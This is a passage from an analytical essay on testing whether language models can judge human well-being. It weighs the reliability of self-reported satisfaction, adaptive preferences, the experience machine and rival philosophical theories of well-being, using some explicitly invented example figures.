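The sizes of effects are much less secure. Economists often divide the effect of unemployment on well-being by the effect of income to work out how much money would make up for losing a job. With income measured in logarithms, a ratio of *m* means that a person's income would have to rise by *e*ᵐ − 1 times its original level. Across the papers that allow the comparison, plausible spacing gives average ratios from 2 to 5:

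*e*² − 1 ≈ 6.4

*e*⁵ − 1 ≈ 147

The compensation could therefore be about 6 or about 147 times a person's income. The second figure is too large to take literally, but with a range this wide, we can learn little from the answers about the exchange rate between money and work. In a single large American dataset, the range was narrower, at $186,000 to $312,000 a year for someone on the median income of $54,000.

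A model that predicts survey answers reproduces the uneven steps in the rating scale, because it has to choose the number that the person would choose. Even if it matched people's answers on unemployment and income perfectly, an employee who used its predictions to estimate how much a pay cut would affect their well-being would still get an unreliable figure. Choices between life stories avoid this particular problem because they don't use a rating scale.

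The way people use the scale can also make a correct model look wrong. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people with more education use the scale slightly more evenly. If people with less education also tend to round their answers up to 10, the survey will understate how much satisfaction rises with education. The older models that predicted a strong rise would then be more accurate than their scores suggest.

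### Outside support for self-reports

Defenders of self-reports can reply that self-reports agree with other kinds of measures. If so, S must be fairly small compared with T, and a model that predicts self-reports well is probably tracking something real.

People's ratings of their own well-being correlate at 0.42 on average with ratings by others who know them, so the answers are not arbitrary. But this correlation is only weak evidence against shared error, because friends learn how someone is doing largely from what that person tells them. Someone who hides an unhappy marriage from an interviewer may also hide it from their sister.

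People's later actions are firmer evidence than their self-reports. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used panel studies from Germany, the UK and Australia to test whether satisfaction in one year predicts "get-me-out-of-here actions" in the next. People who were less satisfied with their home, partner or job were more likely to move, separate or change jobs, and those less satisfied with their health were more likely to go into hospital. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

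The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with themselves in other years, so it doesn't merely reflect gloomy people being more likely than cheerful people to leave things. It was also close to a straight line, further evidence that people space their answers fairly evenly.

The table shows how well each of two predictors forecast these events in the UK: a single satisfaction rating, and a group of facts that includes income, employment, education, marital status and number of children.

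| Event in the following year | R² with satisfaction rating | R² with economic and social facts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.177 | 0.173 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Changing jobs | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Going into hospital | 0.162 | 0.165 |

Across the three countries, the single rating predicted better than the long list of facts in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The R² values look larger than they should because both sets of predictions also use the person's age, the year and the person's average tendency to move, separate or quit.

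However, these ratings concern particular parts of life, while most tests of language models use satisfaction with life as a whole. A person may know that they dislike their job without knowing how well their life is going. Actions can also share errors with reports. Suppose someone blames their job for unhappiness that has another cause. If they rate the job badly and then quit, the rating will predict the action even though the job was not the problem. In the algebra above, quitting would then be a third measure that contains S, so it would be of little use for distinguishing model A from model B.

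Objective conditions provide a check that relies less on one person's beliefs. Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being*, compared life satisfaction across US states with a ranking of how pleasant the states are to live in. Economists had derived the ranking without asking anyone how they felt, partly from the lower wages and higher house prices that people accept to live in attractive places. The correlation was about 0.6. Averaging by state cancels out most of the noise in individual answers, so this correlation is weak evidence of how accurately any one person reports. It is also more relevant to things that differ between states, such as climate, than to friendship or marriage.

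Self-reports also predict health and survival. Scientific American describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and a 2012 study in which more satisfied adolescents went on to report higher incomes. Kaiser and Oswald accept that links with health, longevity and earnings show the answers aren't random, but they don't think such links can confirm that the answers measure feelings. They say brain scans have a similar problem, because a researcher has to trust people's reports of when they are happy before claiming that happiness shows up in a certain part of the brain.

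Together, these checks make it very unlikely that self-reports are mostly error, but they are less useful for finding particular mistakes. Reports could predict divorce and suicide and still overstate or understate how much a higher salary or a shorter commute matters, and these are the comparisons people ask for advice about.

### Whether the checks assume an answer

Each of these checks also assumes something about well-being. Kaiser and Oswald treat leaving a job or a partner as a clear sign of dissatisfaction. Desire-satisfaction theorists can readily accept this, but objective-list theorists may reply that people sometimes leave things that are good for them. Checks against longevity assume that a measure of well-being should correlate with how long people live, although a person can live happily and die young.

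In an article published by Medical Xpress (2019), Lang, a critic of self-reports, suggests that policymakers look at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. These are easier to measure than happiness, but someone still has to decide whether they matter and how much each should count. Bond adds that several measures are better than one, even though people like a single summary score.

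Researchers usually check psychological questionnaires by construct validation. They test whether scores behave as they should if the questionnaire measured what they intend, for example by rising with good health and falling after a job loss. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argue that this method is reasonable in principle, because no single piece of evidence has to be decisive. But they object that well-being researchers rely on a narrow range of statistical evidence and avoid theories of what well-being is. A questionnaire can then pass by correlating with other questionnaires, even if all of them leave out something important.

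Validating a language model would have the same weakness. The model was probably trained on the research that psychologists use to decide which correlations to expect, so its judgments would show many of those correlations even if the research were mistaken. Finding that a model links health with satisfaction and unemployment with dissatisfaction therefore adds little to the evidence from questionnaires.

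Researchers may be able to measure well-being without first settling what it is. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature without a reliable thermometer to start from. They began with the feeling of hot and cold and built instruments that roughly agreed with it. These instruments were more consistent than touch, so scientists could use them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Scientists then compared thermometers with one another and kept improving them. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier one and corrects it.

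Researchers could use self-reports as people once used touch to judge temperature. They can trust the reports provisionally, use them to find other signs of well-being, and then use those signs to correct the reports. Benjamin and colleagues' grey circles are a small step of this kind. But the comparison with temperature is optimistic, because thermometers came to agree closely, whereas measures of pleasure, satisfaction and health may never do so if they measure different things. The algebra above treats actual well-being as a single quantity, T, and philosophers disagree about what that quantity would be.

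A language model could help to correct self-reports only if its estimates contain information that the self-reports lack. Kaiser and Oswald's data suggest a way to check this. A model could estimate a person's job satisfaction from their circumstances, and researchers could test whether the estimate helps to predict who quits once they account for the person's own rating. If it doesn't, the model may be a less accurate copy of the self-report. If it does, the estimate contains information about quitting that the rating lacks, but that information could be about something other than well-being, such as how easily the person could find another job. The researchers would therefore also have to account for job prospects.

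## When reported satisfaction is not the measure of a good life

Suppose researchers could remove every error from self-reports, so that nobody tried to make a good impression and a 7 meant the same thing to everyone. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would be exactly right about how satisfied people are, but it could still give bad advice, because a person may be satisfied with a life that is going badly for them.

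### Learning to want less

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox can't reach the grapes, so he tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by giving up desires they can't fulfil. It is painful to keep wanting something out of reach, so people give up the desire without noticing.

The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people who adapt to deprivation. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes his remark that someone who is ill and underfed can still be happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". A standard example is a housewife whose husband dominates her. Suppose she sincerely rates her life satisfaction at 8 out of 10. A model that predicts 8 is right about her answer. But if she asks whether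 to take a job her husband opposes, and the model advises against it because women like her are satisfied at home, its advice relies on a standard that her situation has lowered.

Elster's definition covers only how a preference forms. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks a definition must also refer to what is good for the person. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with someone's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, and she distrusts a lack of interest in them when it comes from injustice, ignorance or habit. She argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Researchers who adopt Khader's or Nussbaum's definition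 can't identify adaptive preferences from survey answers alone, because they first need a view about what makes lives go well.

It is unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt found signs of them in a study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. David Clark reviewed evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the idea. Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, or overlook a trade-off between two things the person values. A chatbot could easily make the same mistakes. For example, a user who turns down a promotion to look after her father may want the promotion as much as anyone but care more about him.

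Adaptive preferences differ from adaptation, the recovery of reported well-being after events such as widowhood. A widow who feels as well five years after her husband's death as she did before it may still want as much from life, and her recovery is no reason to doubt her reported satisfaction. The housewife's satisfaction may never have fallen, so a panel study that compared her answers over time might find nothing unusual.

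### The experience machine

Satisfaction can also depend on false beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel. They would not know they were on the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them.

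Someone on the machine could truthfully report a satisfaction of 10 out of 10, so a model scored only on reported satisfaction would get full marks for recommending the machine. *The Elements of Well-Being* argues more generally that people can feel satisfied while deluded about almost everything except whether they feel satisfied.

A more ordinary example is the deceived businessman, who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner has been stealing from the firm. Petersen (2008) suggests in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* that our intuitions about this case may be unreliable. In real life, such a man would probably discover the truth and be miserable, and we may find it hard to imagine that he never does. Some people might also prefer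 not to know.

Hedonists can accept that most people recoil from the experience machine but deny that this refutes their theory. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in reading or games for their own sake. Believing that such activities have value beyond pleasure may therefore make people happier, even if the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one thought experiment.

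### What each theory would count as success

These disputes affect how researchers should test a model, because each theory of well-being calls for different evidence.

| Theory | Evidence that a model's advice was good |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Accurate reports show that people felt better over time |
| Desire theory | People chose the option with the relevant facts and still want it years later |
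| Objective-list theory | People gained things such as knowledge, friendship or achievement |
| Perfectionism | People developed and used their human capacities, such as reasoning |

Desire theorists can't accept every choice as evidence of what is good for a person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boy furious with his mother wants to shoot himself to get back at her. Fulfilling that desire would clearly not make his life go well, so many desire theorists look at what a person wants for their life as a whole. But a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want to stay there only because he can't imagine working as a cook or a gardener. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

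This is a problem for a model that can predict what an informed user would want. If the monk would love gardening but doesn't yet want to try it, desire theorists can't say that making him a gardener today would benefit him, because it wouldn't fulfil any desire he has. They could count the model's advice as beneficial only once he came to want the work.

Perfectionists hold that something is good for people when it develops human nature. Like many objective-list theorists, they usually value knowledge and achievement, but they think these are good because they develop human nature. An objective-list theorist may think that knowledge is good for people without further explanation.

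### One recommendation, four scores

Suppose a mathematician must choose between a research post and a job at an insurance company. She asks a model which would be better for her, and it recommends research. Suppose also that many similar mathematicians were randomly assigned to one career or the other, so the careers caused any differences between the groups. The invented figures below describe the two groups after ten years.

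| Evidence | Research | Insurance | Was the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average happiness over many ordinary days | 6.1 | 7.0 | No |
| Average life satisfaction | 6.8 | 7.4 | No |
| Share who know both careers well and still want their own | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| Share whose mathematical ability has grown a great deal | 90% | 30% | Yes |

A hedonist would conclude from the first row that the model gave bad advice. A desire theorist could conclude from the third row that it gave good advice, and a perfectionist would conclude the same from the fourth. If the model had recommended insurance, all four results would be reversed. More data would not settle the disagreement, because everyone already accepts the figures.

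The question is what is good for the mathematician herself. If her research led to better medical scanners, that would be a reason to do it, but not necessarily a benefit to her. Advice can take both into account, but recommending the research because it helps patients is not a judgment about her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do ask whether a project that involves years of discomfort is worth it for their own sake.

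Desire theorists and perfectionists agree here, but they would disagree if she were fully informed and wanted above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, an example from the philosopher John Rawls. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. A perfectionist would object that it wastes her abilities.

Hybrid theories hold that achievements benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. On such a view, a mathematician who enjoys research could be better off doing it even if she would be more satisfied working in insurance. If she came to hate research and wished she had never started, her theorems would not add to her well-being.

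The theories often agree. Friendship is pleasant, most people want it, and it appears on most objective lists. If the employee choosing between two offices would keep close friends in one and be lonely in the other, nearly every theory favours the office near friends, unless the lost pay would cause other serious problems. Researchers could therefore begin by testing models on choices where the evidence favours the same option on every theory, because a model that failed on those would be a poor adviser whichever theory is true.

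### The person's own standards

Life satisfaction has an advantage over the other measures because people decide for themselves what to base it on. If the mathematician takes the insurance job, sings in a choir and is content, a perfectionist has to tell her that she is missing something important. She may reasonably reply that it is up to her to decide what matters in her life.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner defends a version of this reply. He holds that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that meets two conditions. The person must not be mistaken about the parts of their life that matter to them, and their values must not come from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. When both conditions hold, Sumner writes, "the individual is sovereign over her well-being".

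These conditions let us doubt the deceived businessman's satisfaction because he doesn't know the facts, and the housewife's because she never had a chance to form her own values. Neither judgment requires a list of things that everyone should want. But if the choir singer knows what research is like and nobody has pressured her, the conditions give us no reason to doubt her satisfaction.

Sumner counts people as well informed when no further information would change how they judge their lives. Researchers could test for this by asking people how satisfied they are, giving them relevant facts, such as what people like them earn elsewhere, and asking again. They would then score a model's predictions only against the answers that stayed the same. Autonomy would be harder to test for because Sumner does not fully explain what it requires.

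Petersen imagines a stranger holding a toy gun to someone's head and counting to ten. The victim thinks the gun is real and is terrified. Because the terror depends on a false belief, Sumner's theory seems to imply that the victim was not badly off during the threat, which is hard to accept. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

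Sumner also thinks that theories of well-being should not rank some kinds of life above others. Kraut's *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being* (2013) rejects this rule but agrees that many kinds of life are good for people. A perfectionist can take the same position and allow that music develops human capacities as well as mathematics does. Having a view about what is good for people also doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. Someone could believe that research would be better for the singer and still think it wrong for a chatbot to steer her towards it.

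### Judges who know both lives

Perfectionists need some way to test their claims, or a model could defend any recommendation as good for the user's development. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed relying on people who know both of the pleasures being compared. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any sense of moral duty to prefer it, it is the better pleasure, even if it brings more discontent. This is why Mill thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". When these judges disagree, the majority decides.

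Mill was a hedonist and used the test to compare pleasures. Critics object that if reading Shakespeare is a better pleasure because it is nobler, then something other than pleasure seems to matter. This implication makes the test attractive to perfectionists.

For the mathematicians, the judges would be people who have worked both in research and in insurance. Their preferences would add something to ratings from people who have only had one career, who can't compare the two. But most people who change careers do so because they were unhappy in the first. Suppose that 80% of those who switch, in either direction, prefer the job they moved to:

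| People who left research | People who left insurance | Share of all judges who prefer insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | (160 + 10) / 250 = 68% |
| 50 | 200 | (40 + 40) / 250 = 32% |

The majority changes even though each group's preferences stay the same. If research posts were scarce, more people would have to leave research, and Mill's test would favour insurance for a reason unrelated to which career is better. Researchers could avoid this by having people try both careers in random order, but they could do so only for short periods.

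Mill also considered people who love noble things when young and later become lazy and selfish. He thought they had not really chosen the lower pleasures, because they had already lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. This may sometimes be true, but it also lets perfectionists disqualify any judge who disagrees with them. To prevent this, those running a study would have to decide who counts as competent before asking what anyone prefers, for instance by requiring former researchers to show that they can still follow a new proof.

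If a model predicted the judges' preferences, someone who has tried neither career could use it to learn what experienced people recommend. Its success would not show that the judges are right, because their preferences are also self-reports and may reflect the same prejudices as the books and articles the model was trained on.

### Looking back

Hindsight resembles Mill's test, except that the person judges only their own life. Someone who resented years of piano practice may be grateful for them at 40, and this gratitude seems to be evidence that the practice was worth it.

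If the businessman discovers the deception, Sumner allows him to decide that his life went badly or that it was great anyway, and says there is no right way for him to react. But people can look back more than once, and Petersen objects that Sumner's view leaves unclear which of their later, informed assessments has authority. The businessman might be bitter at 60 and forgiving at 70, without learning anything new in between. A model that predicted he would call his life a failure would then be right at 60 and wrong at 70.

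A choice can also shape the values that people later use to judge it. The mathematician may care deeply about theorems after ten years in research, but more about free evenings after ten years in insurance. If she would endorse either life while living it, her approval can't show which is better. Regret is more informative here. If people usually regret one career and endorse the other, a model's recommendation of the first needs justification, whichever theory of well-being is true.

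### More than one kind of score

Researchers can also measure several parts of life separately. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a planned five-year panel study with 202,898 participants in 22 countries. Its flourishing index has two questions on each of six subjects: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One is the usual question about life satisfaction, and others ask how far people agree that they understand their purpose in life or that they always act to promote good.

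A single score can hide differences among the separate ones. People in many richer countries report greater financial security and rate their lives more highly, but average scores for meaning tend to be lower where national income per person is higher. VanderWeele and colleagues don't claim that wealth reduces meaning, but a model that learned only which countries have high life ratings would miss the lower scores for meaning.

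The published figures also allow an estimate of how much the 12 answers overlap. Cronbach's alpha, written α, is higher when answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. It was 0.91 in the United States. If all the questions vary about equally, the average correlation between any two of the *k* questions is:

average correlation = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α) = 0.91 / (12 − 11 × 0.91) ≈ 0.46

In Indonesia, where α was 0.84, the average correlation between answers was about 0.30. The answers are therefore related but far from interchangeable, and a model that predicts life satisfaction well might not predict the other answers well. Researchers could ask a model how each career would affect each part of the mathematician's life and score the predictions separately.

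Combining the scores requires deciding what matters. Adding the two questions on money raises Sweden from 18th to 13th of the 22 countries and lowers Argentina from 6th to 10th. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating these lists as rankings, partly because people may interpret the questions differently in different languages. But even with perfect translations, someone would have to decide whether money is part of a good life or only a means to one.

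The index also relies entirely on self-reports, and VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that its 12 questions mainly cover subjective aspects of life. A selfish person who thinks they always promote good would score highly on the question about doing so. The index has no questions about knowledge or achievement, so the mathematician's theorems would raise her score only indirectly, perhaps by giving her a sense of purpose.

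According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Tyler VanderWeele, who helps lead the study, defends the five subjects other than financial security by saying that nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. This makes most of the index harder to dismiss as one philosopher's ideal. But adaptive preferences could affect such a list too. LibreTexts notes that a group that has learned to keep its ambitions low may leave out things it wrongly thinks it can't achieve.

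### Judgments about imaginary lives

Philosophers usually test theories of well-being against judgments that people still hold after careful thought. For example, simple hedonism implies that an oyster with faint pleasures, if it lived long enough, would have a better life than a fulfilled human. Many people reject this conclusion and count it against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that every theory of well-being ultimately depends on such judgments, although they can be mistaken.

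Researchers could check whether a model's judgments are consistent. Suppose it judges that the businessman's life went well because he never discovered the truth, but that plugging into the experience machine would be bad. Researchers could ask it to explain the difference, and it might give a good reason, such as that the businessman at least ran a real company. If it gives no good reason, or if its verdict changes when the two lives appear in a different order, as GPT-5.4's choices between life stories often did, the judgment deserves little weight.

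Coherence alone is weak evidence that a model judges well, because its judgments can be consistent and still wrong. Contamination is also a severe problem. Any recent model has probably read many discussions of the experience machine, so it could repeat the usual verdict without being able to judge an unfamiliar case. New cases would be a better test, but researchers would have to judge them first, and they may disagree.

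### When a model disagrees with the survey

If people can be satisfied with lives that go badly, a model that disagrees with a survey might be right. That depends first on what researchers asked it. They asked the older models that overrated education to predict how satisfied people were, and the models predicted wrongly. A perfectionist could argue that knowledge is good for people, but that would support the models' answers only if researchers had asked which life was better for the person.

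Even when reported satisfaction is not the measure of a good life, a model whose judgments disagree with it is usually showing a flaw. A wise model might favour education, but so would one that had merely absorbed people's respect for degrees.

The model's judgment is more credible if it correctly predicts that people will change their minds. Suppose it judges that the monk would be better off as a gardener, although monks like him report high satisfaction. Researchers could let some of these monks work in a garden for a year, without telling them the model's judgment, since people readily follow a chatbot's advice. If most of them came to prefer gardening, their new preference would support the model's judgment over their earlier answers.

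Some invented figures show how the evidence would combine. Suppose that the judgments of a model with good judgment would differ from the survey results in 30% of cases like this, and that people with experience of both options would later agree with the model's judgment in 70% of those disputed cases. For a model that had only absorbed popular prejudices, the judgments would differ in 60% of cases, and people would later agree with them in 20% of those.

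Disagreement alone: 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

Disagreement that people later support: (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.20) = 1.75

If both kinds of model seemed equally likely at first, the disagreement alone would lower the chance that this one has good judgment from 50% to 33%. If the monks later supported the model's judgment, that chance would rise to 64%. One case is only modest evidence. But if a model repeatedly predicted correctly how people would change their minds, there would be some reason to trust it when it contradicted a survey.

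Desire theorists and Sumner could accept this test because people's own informed judgments decide the result. A hedonist would also want to know whether the monks felt better in the garden. Some objective-list theorists would say that the model could be right even if every monk tried gardening and went back to the monastery. No survey or experiment could then show whether the model's verdicts reflect good judgment or mere moralizing. The model could still offer an argument for people to examine, but the support for its verdict would come from that argument, which would be just as good if a person had made it.
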